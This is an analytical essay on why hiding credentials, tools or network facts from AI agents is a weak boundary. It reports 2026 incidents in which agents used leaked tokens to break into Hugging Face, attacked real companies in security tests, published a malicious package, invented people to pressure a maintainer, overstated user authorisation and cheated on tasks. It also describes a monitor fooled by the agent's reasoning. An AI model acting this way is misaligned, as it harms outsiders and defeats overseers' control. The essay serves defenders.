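To look for cases beyond those staff had reported, Anthropic had another model check about 10% of the agent's actions during ordinary engineering work. It found occasional further cases of the agent aggressively acquiring tokens and using overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic gives no count, so the card doesn't show how common this behaviour was.

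Anthropic found that better instructions could reduce some of this excess initiative in coding, and it changed Claude Code, its own coding tool, accordingly. PocketOS ran the model in another company's tool, which those changes would not have affected. Two deployments of the same model can therefore differ in how readily they pick up a stray token. A company that stores tokens in readable files is relying on the agent not to pick them up, without controlling how likely it is to do so.

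### What Anthropic reports about later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that reckless actions became less common but still occurred. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and some test runs, and found occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

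In one test, a service accidentally logged out an early version of the model. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. A long random password would have stopped the guessing, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from looking for another way in.

Anthropic also used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. As with earlier models, some of these showed the agent working around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information that it wasn't meant to have. Anthropic again gives no number for this behaviour.

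The 0.01% figure applies to single outputs, and a long task can involve hundreds of them. If each task takes 200 outputs and no task contains more than one incident, a rate just below 0.01% would affect nearly one task in fifty. The true rate may be far lower, since Anthropic published only an upper limit. However, the monitor could count only the incidents it detected.

In September, Anthropic gave the same upper limit for Claude Mythos 5.1. It had found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model had started other agents with their permission checks turned off, so those agents could have acted on whatever they found without the usual approval. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, so these rates are not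 for Anthropic's newest models.

Low rates help a company decide how much to worry about accidents, but they don't create a security boundary, because only the agent's restraint keeps it from using a token it can read.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the largest published incident of this kind, in July 2026, many OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, then published a technical report on the incident.

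The break-in happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. OpenAI did not intend them to have open access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store.

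The agents began using other people's credentials two months earlier, in training. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the package store asking for it. The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file, and this one was allowed to use the web through a controlled service. When its searches failed, it reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed on the internet.

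Nobody had told the agent where the file was or given it the token. It inferred the probable location from the task and found the token by searching. OpenAI describes no software flaw in this step, so the May episode, though it did little damage, is better evidence about undisclosed credentials than the much more serious events of July.

More agents found the notes in the package store and left their own, until they were using the store as a message board. Here too they didn't need to break in, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files. Like PocketOS's domain token, the credential allowed more than its intended job required.

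On 8 July, agents got out of their sandbox and onto the public internet. Agents in several test runs then inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their assigned problems. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the tokens allowed changes to their owners' accounts, and it posted the tokens on the message board.

| Date in 2026 | Credential | Where the agents got it | What they did with it |
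|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | A Hugging Face user's token | Already exposed on the internet | Looked for a missing file |
| 26 May | Six Hugging Face users' tokens | Already exposed on the internet | Created a repository and a relay for web requests |
| 9 July | A login to an unnamed storage service | A public archive of pasted text | Stored files and further credentials |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' tokens | A public dataset | Shared them, and used exposed tokens to work inside Hugging Face |
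| From 11 July | Hugging Face's own internal credentials | Hugging Face's systems, with the help of software flaws | Reached private data and more systems |
| 19 July | A key for issuing administrator tokens at OpenAI | Files left behind by earlier agents | Regained administrator access to the package store |

OpenAI found no evidence that the activity on 26 May contributed to the July break-in.

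### Credentials that pass from agent to agent

OpenAI ran these agents on separate tasks, so a fact in one agent's context did not automatically reach another's, but the message board let agents share facts across tasks. After one agent posted the 14 tokens there, agents in later test runs could use them without searching. One agent took a Hugging Face internal credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset hosted by Hugging Face.

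Hiding a credential protects it less as more agents search for it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a hidden token. If 200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 87%. If the agents share what they find, all of them then have it. Copies of the same model may search in similar ways, which would make the chance lower than 87%, but each additional agent would still increase it.

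Neither object capabilities nor tokens bound to a private key would have spread like this, but the Hugging Face tokens were ordinary bearer tokens.

Credentials also outlasted the agents that had found them. On 19 July, days after the first agents' work on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the package store. The key could produce new administrator tokens, so revoking an old token would not have been enough to keep agents out. During the clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created.

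The tests gave the agents a strong reason to look for help. Of the 898 problems, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to use the board the longer they worked. An agent that can't finish its task the intended way has more time to find an unintended one, and a test that checks only for the right answer rewards it for doing so.

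### What the tokens could not do alone

The agents also needed software vulnerabilities. In July they exploited previously unknown flaws to get from their sandbox to the internet. The exposed tokens gave them a starting point inside Hugging Face, where they exploited further flaws to get from ordinary users' accounts to the company's internal machines. Exploiting these flaws also gave them more powerful credentials, which let them go further.

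By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had tried to cut off the agents' internet connection, a much stronger protection than keeping them ignorant, but the agents exploited a flaw to get around it. The breach was therefore not simply a failure of keeping agents ignorant, and the 14 tokens do not explain all of it. The owners of those tokens had no protection comparable to cutting off the connection, and their accounts were safe only as long as nobody who looked through a public dataset recognised the tokens in it.

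The conditions were also unusual, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI measured far less of this behaviour when it tested a model with its production settings. But it reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards. One of these agents confirmed that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository.

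### How many credentials are exposed

People expose far more secrets than these incidents involved. GitGuardian's study of model-written passwords alone drew on 34 million passwords from GitHub. GitGuardian sells leak detection, so it benefits when leaks look numerous. Its figure counts published strings whether or not they still worked, and some may have been examples or passwords for test machines that no longer exist.

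Agents' own software adds to the supply, through leaky skills like those that Chen and colleagues found.

How long an exposed secret stays dangerous depends mostly on whether it expires and whether its owner knows about the leak. In the OpenAI incident, all 14 tokens in the public dataset still worked when the agent found them. The login from the public text archive also worked, and agents were using it to store files 45 minutes after finding it. OpenAI does not say when the owners first exposed these credentials, so they can't be used to estimate a typical lifetime. Hundreds of the private links that Danish and colleagues tested still worked after at least a year.

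Hugging Face had detected a break-in, so it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July. The owner of a forgotten token in a settings file gets no such warning, so it helps if the token expires automatically. But an agent can use a token that is still valid within seconds of finding it. A company can avoid that risk by having a credential broker, a separate program, hold the token and make approved requests for the agent.

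## Withheld tools and false statements about the environment

An operator decides which tools to tell an agent about, as well as which credentials it can read. Suppose a company's database server offers tools for reading records, adding columns and deleting whole databases, and the company doesn't want its agent to delete anything. It could leave the deletion tool off the list the model sees, have the server refuse the agent's calls to that tool, or write in the agent's instructions that the server can't delete databases. In ordinary use the agent deletes nothing under any of the three, but only the refusal still works if the agent tries to use the tool.

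### Listing a tool and calling it

A model learns about its tools from its context, where the harness puts each tool's name, description and expected inputs. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), finding a tool and using it are separate operations. A program sends `tools/list` to find out what a server offers and `tools/call` to use a tool (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The call includes the tool's name and inputs but no proof that the server ever listed that tool for that program.

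If the server runs whatever tool a call names, an unlisted tool is as exposed as the gym's booking functions that had no button. Its name is also easy to infer, because tool names have to be descriptive enough for a model to understand what the tools do. The specification's examples of valid names include `getUser` and `DATA_EXPORT_v2`. An agent that sees a tool called `create_database` could easily guess the name `delete_database`.

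The server should therefore check each call, as at the gym, because a check in the harness restrains only one agent. MCP has required servers to "implement proper access controls" since the first version of its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Model Context Protocol (2025) also requires the software that runs the model to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool.

A server can use one set of permissions both to list only the tools a caller may use and to refuse calls to the rest. MCP lets the list vary with the credentials sent with a request. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a summary of changes in the July 2026 revision, lists no longer vary from one connection to another. That removes one way for a list to stop matching the permissions, but a developer can still filter the list and forget to check permissions when a tool is called.

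The specification makes the same distinction for data. A server that runs a shopping basket might return a short string identifying the basket, and the model includes that string in later calls. Model Context Protocol calls such a string a handle and warns that, where the server can identify the caller, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. If the server can't identify the caller, the handle works as a bearer token, so it should be hard to guess and expire.

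| What the operator does | What the model learns | What happens if the agent calls the tool anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool off the list | Nothing | The tool runs, unless something checks the call |
| Refuses the call | That the call failed, and perhaps why | The tool does not run |
| States that the tool does not exist | Something false | The tool runs, unless something checks the call, and the agent may misunderstand what it has done |

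A short tool list is still useful. Tool descriptions take up space in the context, and every extra tool is another one the model could choose by mistake. An agent that never sees the deletion tool is unlikely to confuse it with the tool for deleting a column. Leaving the production database's address out of the prompt helps the company in the same way. In both cases, the agent may still find another way to get the same result, as when Anthropic's agent lacked a tool for searching the knowledge base and used a Slack token instead.

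The wording of a refusal also matters, although it enforces nothing. An MCP server returns an "Unknown tool" error when an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, and a cautious developer might return the same error for a forbidden tool to avoid confirming that it exists. The agent then doesn't learn that the tool is deliberately off limits, and may look for another way to do the job. A refusal that states the rule and who can grant an exception at least gives the agent a reason to stop and ask.

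### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

Another risk of telling an agent that something doesn't exist is that the agent may come across it anyway. This happened in a series of security tests that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a fictional company's network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, the company behind the password study, built the environments. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed.

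The statement in the prompts that Claude had no connection was false, but it was not a lie. The lack of a connection was meant to be the boundary, and the prompts only described it. Because the connection was actually open, only the false description remained as a boundary, and the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally block misuse, to measure what the models could do.

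Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

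The search had missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a single run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. On 9 September it published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Three models meet real targets

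The three incidents from the July disclosure involved three different models, and each model reacted differently when signs appeared that its target was real.

| Model | What it made of the signs | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued the attack |
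| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but later recognised a real company | Stopped |

Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model failed to find the flag where it was supposed to be, searched elsewhere and reached the real company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

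Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model obtained and used to get into a live database.

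Partway through, the test environment automatically shut down the research model's target machine. While looking for it, the model found the internet and spent a long time testing whether it was real. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and that the nearby computers were targets for other contestants. It broke into one of them, then recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

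In July, Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. In the later analysis, however, Anthropic restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the company. The model backed off within ten further actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so it may have done so in the original run by luck.

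The model in the fourth incident accidentally made its own target unreachable, saw that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command for ending the exercise failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic later gave the research model a working way to quit without penalty. In every rerun, it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Some of the harm in these cases may therefore have occurred because agents had no permitted way to stop.

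### What the false belief explains

A model may have learned in training not to break into strangers' computers, but it cannot apply that lesson if it believes everything it reaches is simulated. When the network boundary failed, the model's own judgment was the next thing protecting outsiders, and the false prompt had undermined that judgment by giving the model a reason to think no real people would be affected.

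The effect can be strong. Suppose the prompt persuades an agent that the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the agent then finds a detail that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds drop to about 100 to 1. A second such detail lowers them to about 10 to 1 and a third to about even, provided that the three are independent. After the same three details, an agent that started with even odds would be 99.9% sure that the internet was real.

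Anthropic points out that designers of simulated exercises commonly include realistic details, so most such details are not clear evidence that a target lies outside the simulation. An agent that is completely certain it is in a simulation will not change its mind, whatever it finds.

In July Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed, because they were based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It now also finds two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

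The clearest evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly said so for about 1%. The gap was smaller for the research model, with 66% for the copies and 31% for the original. The false prompt can explain why these models started with the wrong belief, but it does little to justify keeping that belief despite so much contrary evidence.

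Mythos 5 also didn't need to be sure that its targets were real in order to stop, because even a 1% chance of attacking a stranger's computer is a good reason to check first. At one point, Anthropic restarted it and asked for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts to see what would have stopped each model.

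- **Mythos 5.** At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger hints of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It was just as likely to go ahead. A single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
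- **The research model.** It backed off in every rerun where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none where the inserted statement called it simulated.
- **Opus 4.7.** Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that. It acted against the company's system in 69% of unedited reruns. When Anthropic added a notice from the system that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of those reruns involved only reading. A firm note from the operator brought it to zero.

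These tests are limited because the edited transcripts can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, the models were continuing from histories that already contained bad behaviour, and other models did much of the grading. But the differences between test conditions are large, and they suggest that the models lacked different facts. Mythos 5 and the research model needed to be told that the targets were real, in terms too plain to explain away, while Opus 4.7 needed to be told that the company had not agreed to take part.

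An agent's false belief can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic gave an automated monitor the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

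Correcting the prompt would not remove every cause. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes its models lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. It built a simulated exercise similar to those in the incidents, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Because it was fake, it is hard to know how they would have acted on a real network.

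### Instructions in place of claims

In its July account, Anthropic wrote that Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if the prompt had told it that it did have internet access. Anthropic also thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had explained which systems were in bounds.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) turned this into advice for outside testers. It asks them to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope, and to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

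The difference matters when the network is open by mistake. An agent that has read the claim and then gets a reply from a website has to explain the contradiction. It can conclude that the prompt was wrong or that the website isn't real, and the second conclusion lets it carry on with the task. An agent that has read the instruction has no contradiction to explain, because the instruction applies whether the network is open or closed. The reply shows it that it is somewhere it shouldn't be.

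The same advice applies to the company with the database server. The instruction "Do not delete any database" remains useful if the agent discovers the deletion tool, but the claim "This server cannot delete databases" becomes dangerous, because an agent that believes it may think calling the tool is harmless.

But an instruction doesn't enforce anything, and its effect can fade quickly. Anthropic took the transcript of the original Mythos 5 run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and inserted a reminder that only the systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic therefore treats the wording of the prompt as one precaution among several. It recommends running these tests by default in a sealed environment with no internet access, verifying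 the seal before each evaluation, and confirming that each task can be solved.

### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. As in Anthropic's tests, the usual filters against misuse were off.

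AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

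These results are evidence against the idea that telling agents the truth about the network would be enough to keep them in bounds. They are not a clean test, though, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent can know that it has internet access and still think that the people it meets there are part of a test.

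Out-Law News, a legal news service, quotes AISI as saying that its agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Like Anthropic's agents, they had to work out for themselves where the exercise ended. AISI had previously been unsure whether models with safety training needed explicit limits. The faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

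The two organisations' figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted break-ins and found them in six of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders. Mythos 5 also accounts for most of the AISI cases, and it behaved much worse than Anthropic's other models in the company's simulated exercise.

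AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also plans to require a justification each time it grants internet access, instead of granting access by default. An agent that needs to download a tool could then reach the site that hosts it but couldn't message strangers, regardless of who it believes they are.

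## The argument that capable agents defeat ignorance, premise by premise

The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and broke into Hugging Face used credentials that nobody had told them about. It is tempting to conclude that keeping a capable agent ignorant never protects anything. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four premises:

1. The protection holds only while the agent lacks some fact.
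2. A capable agent will probably come to have that fact.
3. Having the fact is enough for access.
4. The agent will use it.

If all four premises are true, the protection will probably fail. But when failure requires several steps that are each probable, it may still be unlikely that all of them happen. If an agent has a 60% chance of learning a fact and a 60% chance of using it once learned, the protection fails only 36% of the time.

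A security boundary has to hold even against a party trying to cross it. To judge whether ignorance can serve as one, we must therefore assume that the agent will use whatever it learns. The likelihood of a loss also depends on how the agent tends to behave.

### Protections that depend on a missing fact

An unmentioned address, a private link and a password all stop protecting a database once the agent has the right string. Cutting the network connection or controlling access with object capabilities doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance, because the agent can't turn anything it learns into a network path or an object reference.

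A sceptic could reply that every protection depends on ignorance, because real software has flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through such a flaw. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks why security researchers assume that attackers will find every attack that exists. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Modern cryptography assumes a more realistic attacker, who can't finish a calculation that would take billions of years but will discover any fast method of attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer".

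Pavlovic proposes measuring how hard an attack is to discover by the number of computing steps needed to derive it from a description of the system. One example is a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science with a million-dollar prize. Pavlovic argued in 2011 that such a cipher could guard a bank account holding a million dollars, because the best minds had looked for a proof for years without success, and a thief who found one would leave behind a proof worth more than the stolen money.

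By this measure, an attacker's ignorance of a flaw protects a system in the same way as ignorance of a hidden address, though one may be far harder to find than the other. After discovery, a vendor can repair a flaw and keep the design, whereas a hidden address may have been the only protection. Pavlovic's measure also depends on what the attacker already knows. A model trained on published security research knows more of what many attacks require than most people do, so the protection can shrink even if nobody changes the system.

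### How likely the agent is to learn it

A more capable agent is better at searching and inferring, but no better at guessing a random string. An agent will almost certainly never learn a secret that is long, truly random and stored nowhere it can read. The last condition is the hardest to maintain, because what an agent can read changes whenever someone connects a new tool or saves a new file.

For most other facts, the chance of discovery grows with the number of runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose an agent comes across the production database's address in one run out of every 10,000, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one discovery in N runs is:

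`1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N`

| Runs | Chance of at least one discovery | Average number of runs that have the address, without sharing | The same, if the first finder leaves a note for all later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 90,000 |

Sharing notes doesn't change the chance of a first discovery, but it lets other agents use the address once one has found it. In 100,000 runs, about 90,000 would have had the address, compared with 10 if each agent kept it to itself.

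*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) applies the same formula to cyberattacks and explains why it matters whether attempts are independent. A worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, uses the same attack on every machine. A defence that stops one copy will usually stop them all, so a million copies count for little more than one attempt. Lohn expects AI to make attacks more varied.

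Runs of a single model probably fall in between. If every copy searched exactly the same way, a rate of one in 10,000 could mean one company in 10,000 had left the address where the model always looks. Every run at that company would find it, and no run anywhere else would.

An operator can't easily test whether a fact is hidden well enough. To keep the chance of any discovery in 100,000 runs below 1%, the chance of discovery in each run would have to be below about one in 10 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 30 million test runs without a discovery, and the operator would have to start again after changing the model or the files. With a long random string, the designer can calculate the chance of a correct guess without running any tests.

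### When the fact is not enough

Learning an address or a record's identifier doesn't give an agent access if the server separately checks permission and the agent isn't authorized. The gym's booking system lacked such a check.

But a check may only move the problem. If the server asks for a password, and the password is in a settings file that the agent can read, the same argument applies to the password. The operator has to make access ultimately depend on something the agent can't obtain by reading, inferring or guessing, such as a random secret kept out of its reach, a reference that only the harness holds, or another person's approval.

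A separate check also does nothing if the agent already passes it, as with the budgeting site that Copilot brought up in Microsoft's example.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a case where the checks held. The institute had accidentally set up an unsolvable security exercise. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the systems that administered the test, and this set off an alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

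### Whether the agent will use it

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of a security exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the short, general prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI reports this result for both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. It says Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds.

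OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the result doesn't show how safe the model became. A drop from 50% to 0.5% would still leave one run in 200.

A large number of runs can also cancel the improvement. Suppose an agent finds the production address in one run out of 10,000 and always uses it. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one misuse is about 99.995%. If better instructions make the agent use the address only 1% of the times it finds it, that chance falls to about 10%. But over 10 million runs, it rises back to about 99.995%.

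Training can make a model more willing to use what it finds. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator powers and used them to change the time. The agent earned a reward for this, which can reinforce similar behaviour. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage in July.

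Models from different companies also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and exceeding the limits set for the agent. One agent, told to clear storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team still needed.

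The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and a figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
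| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are only indirect evidence of how agents treat hidden resources. An agent might game a score but leave a stray password alone, or do the opposite. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so an operator who switches models may change the risk nearly as much as OpenAI did by changing the instructions.

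An agent's capability does not seem to determine whether it will break the rules. Every model AISI tested for cheating in its security exercises sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly influence cheating. Its automated monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. In some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

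Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

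Vaid studied agents that cheated to pass an automatic check, not agents that opened protected resources. If the pattern carries over, a note that reveals a password could give later agents the password and, if it also described how the first agent had used it, make them more willing to do the same. Multiplying the average chance that an agent learns a secret by the average chance that it uses it would then underestimate the risk.

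### Secrecy as an extra layer

Hiding something can still be worthwhile when other protections are in place. The newsletter Unsupervised Learning argues that anything that increases an attacker's effort improves security. The value of that improvement depends on how the attacker works.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares secrecy to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but one who survives will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Swire concluded that secrecy is less useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn. He assumed that passwords and keys would stay secret and asked how much else to hide.

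An agent that starts every run with an empty context is like a first-time trespasser, no matter how many runs came before. Secrecy works comparatively well against such an agent, although over 100,000 runs it will still find most of the hidden resources. If the harness saves notes between runs, or agents can leave messages for each other, all three of Swire's conditions apply.

Swire's later version of the model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also includes how much disclosure would help the defender. This matters for agents that aren't trying to break in, such as the one at PocketOS. Telling an agent which systems are off limits gives it a chance to avoid them, but also shows it where they are.

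A company can't use Swire's model to measure how much protection it gets from hiding something. Commenting on a blog by the security expert Shostack (2004), Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list said Swire had not proved the principle at all.

Lohn's mathematics shows that layers of defence protect much less when agents can build on what earlier runs found. Suppose that a company hides both an address and a password, and a run has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding each. Success takes about 100 million runs on average if every run has to find both by itself, but only about 20,000 if agents can write down the address when they find it and then look for the password. If both are in the same settings file, an agent that finds the address also finds the password, so hiding the password adds no further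 protection.

Delay is more useful when the defender can detect attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker has to break 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts. Every attempt has a 5% chance of detection, and after each detection the defender repairs all the defences. An attacker would get through after about 300 attempts without detection, but with it, even 100,000 attackers have less than a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. Doubling the chance of detection reduces that chance of success to about one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that the attackers don't share what they learn, so agents with a message board would do better.

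### Decoy credentials

A company can also hide fake credentials among the real ones. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a practical guide, defines a honeytoken as data that exists only to raise an alert when somebody accesses it. It might be a password that opens nothing and that no program needs, left in a settings file. Anyone who tries it reveals that they are using credentials they happened to find.

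If a folder contains one working token and nine decoys that look just as plausible, an agent that tries them in random order has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm before it reaches the real one. Checking whether a token works before using it, as one of OpenAI's agents did with the Hugging Face tokens, doesn't help, because the check can itself set off the alarm.

Decoys give the defender an advantage, which Pavlovic describes with a game about territory. A defender who only tries to keep attackers out has to guard every route, because an attacker needs just one. Once the attacker is inside, the defender can detect the intrusion from any single sign the attacker fails to hide. In the game, the defender gives up a little territory as bait and uses what it learns to contain the attacker. Pavlovic admits that the model is crude and that it assumes the attacker takes every bait.

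AI agents seem easy to deceive. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models acting as attackers. The company's announcement says that the models fell for deception more often than a comparison group of 47 human red-teamers, professionals who test security by attacking it. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky design decoys that exploit weaknesses specific to language models, such as their biases and limited memory.

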